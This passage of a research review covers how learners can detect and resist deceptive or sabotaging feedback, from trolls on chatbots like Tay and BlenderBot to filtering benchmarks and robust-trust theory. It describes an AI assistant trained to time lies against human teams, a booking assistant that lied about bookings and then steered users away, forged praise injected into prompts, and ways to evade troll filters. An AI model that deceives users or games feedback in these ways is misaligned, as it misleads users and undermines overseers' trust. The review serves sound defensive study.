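A speaker who knows the correct name believes it, and any other speaker believes a random name. Helpful speakers tend to say the name they believe, and unhelpful speakers tend to say something else.

In *Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust*, Eaves and Shafto (2016) use a simpler version with four possible names, in which helpful speakers always say what they believe and unhelpful speakers never do. A knowledgeable speaker is therefore always right if helpful and always wrong if unhelpful. An ignorant speaker is right a quarter of the time whatever their intention, because an ignorant liar who avoids stating a false belief sometimes gives the true name by accident. The four combinations produce only three kinds of behaviour,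 so an ignorant speaker's intentions are hard to determine.

Suppose a child thinks any speaker has a 60% chance of being knowledgeable and, independently, a 60% chance of being helpful, the values that best fitted four-year-olds in the 2012 study. If a speaker then misnames familiar objects and both traits stay fixed, the probability that the speaker is a knowledgeable liar rises from 24% to 44% after one wrong name, 59% after three and 91% after ten.

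The model reaches 91% because it treats an ignorant speaker's beliefs as new guesses each time. It has no category for a sincere person who has learned the wrong names. If a child initially considered such a person as likely as a knowledgeable liar, the two would remain equally likely after any number of wrong names, since both would give a wrong name every time. Eaves and Shafto acknowledge that helpful informants may hold misconceptions, but the calculation does not include consistent misconceptions.

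Across the four experiments that Shafto and colleagues modelled, the predictions correlated well with four-year-olds' choices (r = 0.82). Only one experiment involved deliberate deception. In it, children watched a puppet look under two cups, so they knew it had seen where a sweet was hidden. The experimenter then told them that the puppet always lied, so they did not have to infer the deception from its answers. About 77% of four-year-olds chose the cup that the puppet did not point to, while three-year-olds kept trusting it. Shafto and colleagues explain the difference by younger children's stronger expectation that people are helpful, though they note that three-year-olds may not have understood the word "liar".

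Shafto and colleagues also say that few real people always lie, and that someone may sometimes tell the truth in order to deceive. Adults find misleading information difficult too. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) asked people to guess the size and position of a rectangle from clues given by providers with different intentions. They report limits in how well participants reasoned about random and deliberately misleading clues.

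### Why behaviour fits many intentions

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that collecting more answers would not remove the difficulty. The paper describes a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so even perfect knowledge of what a person does in every situation does not rule out any goal.

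The trainer who is wrong only near the ghost could fit any of these descriptions:

- They want Pac-Man to win but misunderstand how the ghost moves.
- They want Pac-Man caught near the ghost and judge every move perfectly for that purpose.
- They want the exact opposite of the first trainer, but pursue it exactly backwards.
- They want nothing and press the buttons according to a fixed rule.

The usual preference for simpler explanations does not rule out the third description, even though it sounds absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the program, so the third description is about as simple as the sensible one. The fixed-rule description is among the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account of human goals and biases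 is more complex than these, but they offer this as a conjecture. The whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make any chosen explanation short.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply. Kurve and colleagues make such an assumption when they count a worker who reliably avoids the right answer as adversarial. Shafto and colleagues also make one when they give a speaker a 60% chance of being helpful.

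The theorem is less discouraging for a manager of trainers than it sounds, because it covers every conceivable planner, and a manager can reasonably ignore people who want to lose and accidentally play to win. But the first two descriptions are both of ordinary people, and a manager can't tell which is true from ordinary assumptions about human behaviour.

### Patterns that separate malice from misconception

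A score well below chance can still rule out simple ignorance, and forensic psychologists use this to detect people who feign a disability. Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, repeatedly asked a theft suspect which of two small sets of coins was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. A guesser would get the first ten wrong only about once in a thousand attempts, so something other than guessing was producing the answers. But if the less valuable set had always contained more coins, someone who sincerely believed that more coins meant more money would also have failed every time.

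Many people who fake ignorance avoid scoring below chance. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reviews earlier experiments in which about 40% of people told to feign a deficit chose wrong answers, and 45–50% mixed right and wrong ones to look like guessers. Orthey and colleagues studied 73 people who used the second strategy to fake red-green colour blindness over 100 trials. When some trials looked harder than others, 28% of the fakers showed a significant link between how hard a trial looked and whether they answered correctly, compared with 5% of simulated guessers. Checking for this link helps somewhat but misses most fakers. However, a trainer who hides in this way does limited harm, because a learner can safely ignore answers that are no better than chance.

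The table compares what a sincere misconception and deliberate deception could each produce.

| Pattern of answers | Sincere misconception | Deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer in one kind of situation, right answers elsewhere | Yes | Yes |
| Right on easy tasks, below chance on harder ones | Yes, if the harder tasks contain a common trap | Yes, from a crafty adversary |
| Almost never right, with the wrong answers scattered | Unlikely | Yes, from a simple adversary |
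| Right when a question looks like a test, below chance on equivalent questions that do not | Unlikely | Yes |

Scattered wrong answers are suspicious because a misconception usually leads to a particular wrong answer. Someone who confuses two countries will name the same wrong one repeatedly, while someone who avoids the right answer without favouring any other probably knows what it is. This clue is unavailable when the trainer only says "good" or "bad", because each question then has only one wrong answer.

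For such trainers, it is more useful to check whether accuracy changes when a question looks like a test. A trainer with a misconception about the ghost should make the same error whether or not it does. A lazy trainer could also be less accurate on ordinary questions, but their score should fall towards chance, not below it. A manager could therefore present matching positions in two forms, one of them obviously a test, and compare the results. The comparison needs enough of the positions the saboteur targets to be reliable, and a saboteur who lies on both forms will look like someone with a misconception.

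Evidence about motives has to come from something other than the trainers' answers. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) examines how people consider an adviser's incentives and intentions when judging advice. If two trainers give identical answers, with the same errors near the ghost, but only one earns money when Pac-Man is caught, that is a reason to suspect the one who profits.

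## Helpers and trolls teaching a chatbot

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot aimed at 18- to 24-year-olds, which soon posted racist messages and denied the Holocaust. According to the BBC's report *Tay*, Microsoft switched it off within 24 hours and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". Tay became a well-known early example of users teaching a chatbot to misbehave, but how much it learned from them is uncertain. Microsoft did not explain the attack, and PCWorld reported that many people believed users had told Tay to "repeat after me", which may also have added the repeated phrases to its vocabulary.

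Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 and intended it to learn from its users. They could give each reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and choose a reason for a thumbs down. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that the chatbot did not change while people talked to it. Meta planned to retrain it in large batches, which left time to decide whose feedback to use. Its researchers divided users into helpers, who are engaged and sincere, and trolls, who may be malicious or careless.

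### A benchmark with simulated trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues built a benchmark called SafetyMix in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). It tests how well a classifier can learn to tell safe messages from unsafe ones when a mix of helpers and trolls teaches it. Simulated users supply both the messages and the labels. This is simpler than reinforcement learning, because the classifier's mistakes don't affect which messages it sees next.

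The messages came from a pool of 30,000 written by crowdworkers. Half were plain, and half were adversarial, meaning the writers had tried to make them hard to classify, for example by writing an insult without swear words. Each training set had only 200 messages, about ten per user, and half of the users were trolls.

A lazy troll labels 80% of messages at random, so about 40% of the labels are wrong and the troll's reliability, C, is 0.6. A flipping troll reverses 80% of labels, which gives a C of 0.2. A gaslight troll sends only adversarial unsafe messages and marks every one safe, which gives a C of 0.

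SafetyMix has no task reward to check these labels against, and each user labels their own messages, so users' labels can rarely be compared directly. The learner can compare users only through a model it has trained on all of their answers, as in the experiments of Hosseini and colleagues.

### Filtering by message and by user

Ju and colleagues' filters look for labels that such a model would not have predicted. They use cross-validation, which splits the training messages into several parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses that model to predict the labels in the part left out. Repeating this for each part gives a prediction for every message from a model that was not trained on that message.

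The message filter removes every message whose label disagrees with the prediction. The whole-user filter removes all messages from any user whose share of disagreeing labels exceeds a threshold. A third method removes the worst users first, then filters the remaining messages one by one.

A calculation shows why grouping messages by user helps. Suppose the models are right 70% of the time, which is about how well the unfiltered classifier did with flipping trolls, and their errors are independent. The message filter would then catch 70% of false labels but also remove 30% of true ones. A helper's labels would disagree with the predictions 30% of the time, and a flipping troll's 62% of the time. If each user has ten messages, a whole-user filter that removes anyone whose labels disagree more than half the time would remove about 68% of the trolls and only 5% of the helpers.

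When trolls flipped their labels, the message filter caught 68% of the false labels, and 57% of the labels it removed were false. The whole-user filter caught 69% of the false labels, and 67% of the labels it removed were false.

Ju and colleagues then tested the final classifiers on 1,000 plain messages with correct labels. They gave the safe and unsafe messages equal weight, so a classifier that called everything safe would have an error rate of 50%. The table shows the average error rates over ten runs.

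| Behaviour of the trolls | No filter | Message filter | Whole-user filter | Both combined | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trolls present | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Lazy: random labels on 80% of messages | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Flipping: reversed labels on 80% of messages | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Flipping, with adversarial messages only | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
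| Marking everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Marking everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight: only unsafe messages, all marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

The message filter alone did as well as the combined method against lazy trolls, whose errors are random. Information about users helped more when the trolls' errors were systematic. With flipping trolls, for example, the combined method cut the error rate to 12%, compared with 19% for the message filter. The whole-user filter did worse than either, which Ju and colleagues attribute to its discarding the trolls' correct labels.

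They also tried a softer score that averages a message's score with those of the same user's other messages. With this score, the error rate was 15% with flipping trolls and 9% with lazy ones. Without trolls, the rate stayed at 4%, whereas the combined method raised it slightly by removing some of the helpers' messages.

These rates come from a 2022 classifier with 128 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A larger model might detect more of the false labels using what it learned about insults in earlier training. That training would provide an independent check on the labels, because the trolls had no part in it.

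### When the filter removes the honest labels

None of the filters improved on ordinary training when the trolls were gaslighters, and most made the classifier worse.

The message filter probably failed because the trolls had already influenced the model that was judging them. They supplied 100 of the 200 messages, all unsafe and all marked safe. The helpers marked only some of their own 100 messages safe, so most of the messages labeled "safe" were unsafe. A model trained on these labels tends to classify insults as safe, so its predictions match the trolls' labels and conflict with those of a helper who marks an insult unsafe. The filter then removes the helper's label, which leaves the next model with even less evidence that insults are unsafe. A similar loop helped the colluders who took over MTIRL's verdicts.

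The detection figures fit this explanation. The message filter caught only 12% of the gaslight trolls' labels, and 29% of the labels it removed were false. In a training set of 200 messages, it would remove about 12 false labels and 29 true ones.

The whole-user filter needs a different explanation. Ju and colleagues report that it removed 63% of the gaslight trolls' messages and none of the helpers', yet the error rate rose to 38%. The combined method removed the same share of false labels and also some true ones, but had a lower error rate, 28%. It is also odd that the whole-user filter found so many trolls, since the message filter used the same kind of disagreement and caught few. Ju and colleagues do not resolve this.

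One possible cause is the validation set, 24 extra messages that Ju and colleagues used to decide when to stop training and to tune the filters. These came from the same mixture of users, so a classifier that labeled unsafe messages safe could score well on them. A clean validation set of reasonable size would have shown that the filters were doing harm.

Ju and colleagues suggest two other causes: the labels were unbalanced, and none of the adversarial messages had a correct label. The combined method worked well against trolls who flipped labels on adversarial messages but left one label in five correct, which gives some support to the second cause. If that cause is right, adding some adversarial messages with trusted labels could help. Better filtering alone could also help, since a perfect filter brought the error rate down to 5%.

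The benchmark probably understates the harm that gaslight trolls do. All the test messages were plain, but the trolls put false labels only on adversarial ones. The classifier's error rate was probably higher than 21% on the disguised insults that the trolls were teaching it to accept.

### BlenderBot 3's real users

Ju and colleagues also tried their approach on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3 in 81 conversations. Three crowdworkers judged whether each message was a good response. In the data these messages came from, crowdworkers rated 31% of people's messages as poor, and 42% of the poor ones as rude or inappropriate.

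An existing safety classifier scored each message. The researchers compared using this score alone with averaging in the scores of the same person's other messages. Averaging identified poor messages more accurately, though the paper shows this only as a curve.

This result suggests that people who send bad messages tend to send more than one. The test included no thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, so it doesn't show that the method can detect false feedback. Many of the poor messages were also just off topic or nonsensical, so their writers may not have been trying to sabotage the chatbot.

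People who are rude to a chatbot may still rate it fairly. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 227,000 conversations with BlenderBot 3 and classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. In standard conversations, crowdworkers approved of 92% of the replies that users had liked, compared with 85% of those without feedback. In adversarial conversations, the figures were 81% and 77%. Likes from adversarial conversations were therefore less informative, but the liked replies were still better on average. Users in adversarial conversations were also about as accurate as others in reporting off-topic replies.

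Removing everyone who insults the chatbot would therefore discard a lot of honest feedback and miss polite users who deliberately give false feedback. But these are averages, and a small group of users who lied about particular topics would barely change them.

Xu and colleagues then applied the whole-user filter to real feedback, using 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train a model that predicts whether a reply is good. The table shows the model's accuracy with different training data, both on good and bad replies (second column) and on safe and unsafe messages from a separate test (third column).

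| Training data | Accuracy on good and bad replies | Accuracy on safe and unsafe messages |
|---|---|---|
| Users' feedback, unfiltered | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' feedback, filtered | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and filtered users' feedback | 89.2% | 87.6% |

The filter helped only a little. The 22,928 labels from paid crowdworkers were much more useful, although there were only about a quarter as many. Part of their advantage may come from the test, because crowdworkers also decided which replies in it were good. That would not explain the results on a separate safety dataset, where adding filtered user feedback to the crowdworkers' labels lowered accuracy by almost three percentage points.

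For the final chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues also discarded positive examples from users whose conversations contained unsafe messages. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the new chatbot's replies good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The researchers had also added crowdworkers' labels, changed the training method and trained the chatbot over three rounds, so this improvement is weak evidence that the filter helped.

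### Praise for unsafe answers

Real users produce a pattern similar to that of gaslight trolls without meaning to deceive anyone. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large collections of conversations with language models. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. They found on inspection that users tended to praise a model for answering an inappropriate request instead of refusing. In one collection, many users were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules and used praise to encourage it.

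A user who praises a harmful answer may be sincere, because the answer was what they wanted. A model that learns from the praise is still trained on an unsafe example labeled as good. Estimating the user's honesty would not help here, because the user and the developer disagree about what a good answer is.

Meta ran into this problem when it trained a later assistant, Meta AI, on the heart reactions users attach to replies. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that a model trained to predict hearts sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users rarely heart a refusal. They tried to remove such examples with a small safety classifier, but this made little difference. They eventually kept the adversarial examples and added a separate safety score, trained on expert annotators' judgments.

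That score is an outside check because users have no control over it. It did not remove the conflict entirely. The version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them in a live test, but both versions trained on hearts had lower safety scores than the one trained without them.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, check each piece of feedback instead. When a user asks for a better answer, the system writes a revision, scores both versions with a reward model, and discards the revision if it scores lower than the original. This could stop a user from teaching the system a plainly worse answer. But the score also depends on a summary of the user's preferences, which the system writes from that user's past conversations, so a patient saboteur might be able to influence the check.

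Filtering can also change what the learner does wrong. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes a 2024 experiment in which a booking assistant trained on user feedback learned to lie about having made bookings. When the researchers filtered the training data, the assistant stopped lying but began to get good feedback by steering users away from booking, which was harder to detect.

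A system can sometimes check where feedback came from without judging the person who gave it. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, studied programs that rewrite their own instructions in response to scores. They found that attackers could hide forged praise for harmful answers inside ordinary requests. Marking the user's text as possibly untrustworthy cut the resulting rise in the attack success rate from 23 percentage points to 7.

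### Trolls who know about the filter

SafetyMix's trolls follow a fixed rule and don't try to stay below the filter's threshold. A more careful troll could reverse three labels in ten instead of eight. In the earlier calculation, with models that are right 70% of the time, this troll's labels would disagree with the predictions 42% of the time. The whole-user filter would then remove the troll about 20% of the time instead of 68%. The troll could also use all three false labels on one topic, which would be small-scale targeted corruption.

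Experiments on sites that rank chatbots by asking users to compare their answers suggest that such tactics work. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) proposes identifying malicious voters by how far their choices differ from those of ordinary users. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), attackers who mixed in some normal votes reduced the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of the improvement in their model's ranking. Attackers can also spread their votes over several accounts, so that each account's record is too short to stand out.

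## Advisers who keep a good record while misleading

In a system that measures accuracy, honest answers can both hide a saboteur and earn the saboteur influence. An adviser can build trust with good answers and then use that trust to pass off a few lies, and a program can learn when best to lie. A learner can go wrong even when all its judges are honest, if someone else decides who judges what.

### Earning trust and then spending it

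Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. The person can judge reliability only from actions, so an adviser becomes credible by consistently giving accurate information. A hostile adviser therefore has a reason to behave like a friend until exploiting that reputation is to its advantage.

A hostile adviser can do harm now by lying, but will lose influence if the lie is discovered. Telling the truth preserves that influence but helps the person the adviser wants to harm. The adviser therefore does best to tell the truth while little is at stake, and to lie when a decision is important enough or when few decisions remain. In Pac-Man, advice that saves one step gains the learner 1 point, and advice that gets Pac-Man caught loses 500. A saboteur could give 50 tips that each save a step, then tell one lie that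 gets Pac-Man caught, and the learner would end up 450 points worse off.

A simple trust score shows how long a good record lasts:

trust = (right answers + 1) / (all answers + 2)

MTIRL's score takes this form when the base rate is 0.5 and every answer counts as one full unit of evidence. An adviser with 50 correct answers scores 51/52, or 0.98. If the adviser then lies five times, the score falls to 51/57, or 0.89, but only if the learner recognizes all five answers as false. The adviser would have to lie 51 times in a row to bring the score below 0.5.

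Suppose the learner uses this score as C in policy shaping, and all five lies praise the same bad move. After the first lie, the learner puts the odds that the move is good at 51 to 1. After the fifth, C has fallen to 0.89, but the odds have risen to about 44,000 to 1, because the learner counts each lie as new evidence.

This adviser starts lying only after building a long, good record, so giving more weight to recent answers would expose the lies. Separate estimates for groups of states would not, because the lies aren't confined to a few states, as they are for the trainer who lies only near the ghost.

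### The cost of forgetting

Suppose each new answer reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, so the score mostly reflects the last ten or so. The table compares this score with one that weights all answers equally.

| Point in the record | Never forgets | Forgets 10% per answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 50 correct answers | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| After five lies | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| After 29 more correct answers | 0.93 | 0.90 |
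| After many such cycles, just before the next lies | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The forgetful score reacts much faster, and two more lies would take it below 0.5. But if an adviser keeps alternating 29 truths with five lies, the forgetful score returns to 0.90 after each run of truths, while the other score gradually settles at 0.85.

Forgetting also affects honest trainers' scores. Under this rule, a trainer who is never wrong cannot score above 0.92. A trainer who is right 80% of the time and errs at random averages only 0.75. That trainer's score typically differs from the average by about 0.08, no matter how long they serve.

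A designer could instead give errors more weight. If one error weighed as much as ten correct answers, five lies would lower the score of the adviser with 50 correct answers to 0.5. But an honest trainer who is right 90% of the time would score about 0.47, and the learner would start to reverse that trainer's judgments.

It is also hard to tell a lie from an honest mistake. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to people whose private information is unreliable, such as financial insiders. An opportunist can then mislead the public repeatedly without the public ever fully finding out.

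Suppose an honest adviser is right 90% of the time. A dishonest one has equally good information but reverses one answer in ten, and so is right 82% of the time. One wrong answer multiplies the odds of dishonesty by only 1.8, whereas it would be proof if honest advisers never erred. The dishonest adviser must give about 100 answers on average, ten of them lies, before the record multiplies those odds by 20. An adviser who lied less often as suspicion grew could take longer to detect.

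### Why camouflage may leave useful information

Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016), in *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*, conclude that building a long honest record and then lying is far from the worst thing an adviser could do. They study systems in which advisers rate targets, such as online sellers, for other users, and they call this pattern a camouflage attack.

They measure harm by how little a user can learn from the ratings. An adviser observes whether a target is good or bad, and both are equally likely, so learning what the adviser saw gives the user one bit of information. A rating that is certain to be true gives the whole bit, and so does one that is certain to be false, because the user can reverse it. The user loses information only when unsure whether the rating is true or false.

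The result depends on what users find out afterwards. A *blind* user never learns whether earlier ratings were true, an *aware* user always does, and a *general* user can tell with limited accuracy, as when ratings are partly a matter of taste. A learner is closer to an aware user if it has a reliable task reward, and closer to a blind user if it doesn't.

The table applies the theorems of Wang and colleagues to five ratings from one adviser, drawn from a crowd in which 80% are honest. The ratings could carry at most five bits. (The printed shortcut for camouflage against blind users leaves out a term, so that figure comes from the general theorem.)

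| What the dishonest advisers do | Bits left for a blind user | Bits left for an aware user |
|---|---|---|
| Always lie | 1.39 | 4.28 |
| Tell the truth three times, then lie | 3.56 | 4.28 |
| Follow a random sequence with at least one lie | 2.60 | 3.29 |

An adviser gains nothing by pretending to be honest with a blind user, who cannot see its good record. Its early truths give the user information without building trust, so always lying is the most harmful strategy against such a user.

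Against an aware user, camouflage does exactly as much harm as lying from the start, because in both cases the first lie exposes the adviser and the user can reverse every later rating. The most harmful strategy is to be unpredictable. With five ratings, the attacker picks at random from the 31 sequences of truths and lies that contain at least one lie. The first rating is then truthful 48% of the time, and the chance of a truthful rating falls as an honest streak continues. Some pretence of honesty therefore helps the attacker, but starting with the truth more than half the time was not the best strategy in any case that Wang and colleagues examined.

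Hindsight also makes it hard for attackers to make ratings worthless. They can do so for a blind user if they make up at least half of the advisers. For an aware user who receives five ratings, they must outnumber honest advisers by at least 31 to 1, and each further rating roughly doubles that ratio. Wang and colleagues found the same threshold in numerical tests of users with limited hindsight.

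These figures describe an ideal user who knows both the share of honest advisers and the attackers' strategy, whereas a trust score is calculated without either. The aware user in the table reverses everything the adviser says after the first lie, while the simple score from earlier still rates the adviser at 0.89 after five lies.

The measure also treats all ratings as equally important. With camouflage, the aware user's entire loss comes from one rating, the first lie, and the attacker chooses when to tell it. If the other four ratings concern single steps and the lie concerns the ghost, the user can keep 4.28 of the five bits and still lose the game. The finding is compatible with Sobel's because camouflage leaves a lot of information intact but lets a hostile adviser choose which part to spoil.

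### An adviser that learns when to lie

To time a lie well, an adviser has to predict how much trust it will lose. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) built a program that makes this prediction. The program advises people, which reverses the roles in interactive reinforcement learning, but it faces the same problem as a dishonest trainer.

Teams of three university students played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In each round, they chose a difficulty level, answered the question individually, saw the assistant's answer, and then discussed the question. Each player divided influence points among the three players and the assistant. The team scored the points that went to anyone with the right answer, so knowing whom to trust helped the team score more. The players learned the right answer after every round, which made them aware users in the sense of Wang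 and colleagues.

For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. For the last 15, it secretly tried to lower the team's score. It lied in rounds when the most accurate player so far was wrong, by giving the same answer as that player. It was right when all three players were right and wrong when all three were wrong, so its choice mattered only when the players disagreed.

The assistant planned its lies with one of two models of trust. The first, a cognitive model, counts successes and failures. A player's trust in a teammate follows a distribution whose average is

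(1 + w_s · successes) / (2 + w_s · successes + w_f · failures)

where w_s and w_f say how strongly the player reacts to each. With both equal to 1, this is the simple trust score from earlier. The model allows different weights for people and for the assistant, and then rescales each player's trust so that it adds up to 1. The researchers estimated its parameters after the tenth round.

The second model is a small neural network. It uses the round number, who is right in the current round, and everyone's accuracy over the previous five rounds to predict how players will divide their points. With either model, the assistant simulated the results of lying and of telling the truth, then chose whichever would do more damage over time. It planned to the end of the game with the cognitive model and five rounds ahead with the network.

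The network-based attack, used on 13 teams, significantly lowered the average score per round (p < 0.01). The cognitive-model attack, used on 12 teams, had a smaller, statistically insignificant effect (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attacks was significant (p < 0.05). One online summary, PaperNotes' *Learning to Lie*, gives the losses as 24% and 15%.

The network probably did more damage because it predicted people better. In the 2025 version of the paper, the cognitive model was worse at predicting how players would divide their points than an assumption of equal shares. According to the abstract of *Learning to Lie* for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, the cognitive model is not far behind the network.

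Every team faced an attack, so there is no comparison group whose assistant stayed helpful for all 25 rounds. Players chose nearly the same mix of easy, medium and hard questions in both phases, so harder questions probably do not explain the drop. But the baseline is ten rounds with a good assistant, so the losses include the effects of both losing good advice and receiving bad advice. They do not show how the teams would have done with no assistant.

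Under the network-based attack, the players grew suspicious and gave steadily fewer points to the assistant's answers, but Musaffar and colleagues say this happened only after significant harm. The teams did not learn to favour their best player or to discount their worst one. The assistant may have contributed to this by agreeing with the best player's mistakes, because each such lie made that player look less reliable too.

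Language models resisted the attack no better than the human teams did. The researchers replayed the human games to four models: GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model saw the players' answers, their chat and everyone's past results, but not the questions, and divided the points itself. All four scored significantly lower during the attack. Over the whole game, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the human teams, and the other three did slightly worse. The scores of the two models that reason step by step fell the most, mainly because they had been so high before the attack.

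The models' instructions had warned them that a teammate might be malicious and "give a wrong answer consistently on purpose". This describes someone who always lies, whereas the assistant had been right three times out of four and now chose when to mislead. GPT-4o-mini scored about the same when it saw only the last three rounds instead of the full history, so forgetting the assistant's good start did not protect it.

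### Watching the adviser's behaviour

*Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) used the same games to test whether a language model observing from outside the team could spot the hostile assistant. The model saw the chat, the answers chosen and the division of points, but not the trivia questions. It had to decide whether the assistant was helpful or malicious in a given stretch of the game.

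Given ten rounds, GPT-4.1 was right 81% of the time and o3 82%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o did no better than guessing. Given a single round, none of the models flagged anything unless the researchers had trained it for the task. After training on 50 single rounds, GPT-4.1-mini caught every malicious round but also flagged about 18% of the helpful ones. Accusing the assistant only after three flagged rounds gave about 78% accuracy.

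This is encouraging for models that are now old, but an observer that needs ten rounds leaves the assistant most of its 15 hostile rounds to do damage. It is also unclear whether the observer had the right answers, because the paper lists them among the observer's data in one passage and reports in another that the researchers withheld them. Without them, the observer had no outside check on the assistant and could only look for suspicious patterns. The assistant also planned its lies around the players' trust without accounting for an observer, and Musaffar and colleagues offer no guarantee that their method would catch an assistant that learns to avoid detection.

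### Limiting how far one recommendation can move a decision

A decision-maker can also limit the damage without identifying the liar. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) work out how to use advice from someone who may be hostile. In their model, the adviser reports a belief about the world, such as "a 95% chance that this is true". With a known probability, the adviser is aligned and reports honestly. Otherwise, the adviser can say anything, and the decision-maker prepares for whatever would do the most harm.

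The best rule uses a *trust region*, a set of moderate reports that the decision-maker takes at face value. If a report falls outside the region, the decision-maker acts as if the adviser had reported a belief on the region's edge. This limits the effect of extreme claims, which a hostile adviser could otherwise use to provoke a strong reaction.

Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false, and the adviser knows which. The decision-maker estimates the probability that it is true, and the penalty is the square of the error. If the adviser is aligned with probability 0.9, the best trust region runs from 10% to 90%. When the adviser claims to be certain that the statement is true, the decision-maker should act as if it were 90% likely. If the probability of alignment is 0.6, the region shrinks to between 40% and 60%. If it is 0.5 or lower, the decision-maker should ignore the adviser.

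That threshold of one half applies whenever the world has only two possible states. With more states it can be lower, sometimes as low as one divided by the number of states, so a rather unreliable adviser can still be worth hearing. If the decision-maker has only two possible actions and no information of their own, however, the best rule is generally either to follow the adviser completely or to ignore them.

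Dworczak and Smolin do not discuss reinforcement learning, but a learner could apply a similar limit in policy shaping. The formula already limits a single judgment from a trainer with C = 0.89 to odds of 8.5 to 1. Repeated judgments can exceed that limit, which is how five lies about one move reached 44,000 to 1. The learner could cap each trainer's total influence on any one move at 8.5 to 1, however often the trainer repeats the judgment. Three honest trainers with C = 0.7 who all objected to the move could then outweigh the liar, because their combined odds against the move would be 12.7 to 1.

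The cap would waste some honest feedback, because repeated judgments add new evidence when a trainer's errors are random. Ten judgments from an honest trainer with C = 0.7 would typically support the truth by about 30 to 1, but a cap at the strength of a single judgment would limit this to 2.3 to 1. A designer has to decide whether random error or deliberate repetition is the greater risk.

The theory's main weakness for this purpose is its assumption that the probability of alignment is known. A learner would probably estimate it from the adviser's record, and a patient saboteur can make that record look excellent. After 50 correct answers, the simple trust score would imply a trust region of 2% to 98%, which offers little protection. A limit helps against this adviser only if the designer bases it on something other than past accuracy, such as what the adviser stands to gain, or keeps it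 tight regardless of the record wherever a mistake would be very harmful.

### Honest feedback chosen by a dishonest collector

*Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) describes a form of manipulation in which nobody who gives feedback lies. The manipulator is the feedback collector, not a trainer, and decides which people judge which items. The name comes from electoral gerrymandering, in which politicians redraw voting districts to change the result.

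Suppose one person is strict about medical advice and relaxed about insults, and another is the opposite. A collector who wants more answers labelled unsafe can assign each person the topic they are strict about. Both people still do the same amount of work and give their honest opinions. This works only if people's strictness varies by topic, because someone who is equally strict about everything adds the same number of unsafe labels whichever topic they are assigned.

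Liu and colleagues tested this on DICES, a collection of human judgments about the safety of chatbot conversations. Because 104 people had each judged all 350 conversations, the researchers could simulate a collector by choosing which recorded judgments to use. Each person contributed judgments on three of 104 training conversations, and each conversation received three judgments, with a fixed number from each gender. The collector could not see these judgments in advance, so it predicted them from each person's judgments on 100 other conversations. It then chose the assignment of people to conversations with the most predicted "unsafe" labels. The researchers trained a language model with two billion parameters on the average judgment for each conversation, without telling it who the judges were.

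In one split of the data, the model trained on ordinary assignments flagged 15.64% of new conversations as unsafe, while the model trained on the collector's assignments flagged 72.37%. In a second split, the figures were 0% and 5.02%. All the models were trained using the same procedure and only real judgments.

The first result looks exceptional. In two tests on a larger set of conversations, the collector's assignments raised the rate by about 9 and 6 points compared with the average of six ordinary assignments, and the 95% interval for the smaller increase included zero. The smaller increase depended heavily on which ordinary assignments were used for comparison, since an earlier test against two others showed a 5.5-point decrease. With a different language model, the original two splits gave increases of 37 and 2.4 points. The collector can have a large effect on some data, but an effect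 of several points seems more typical.

In the largest of the four tests, pairs of models trained on different ordinary assignments also disagreed, on an average of 13% of conversations. When so few people judge each item, who they are affects the resulting model, even if nobody chooses them strategically.

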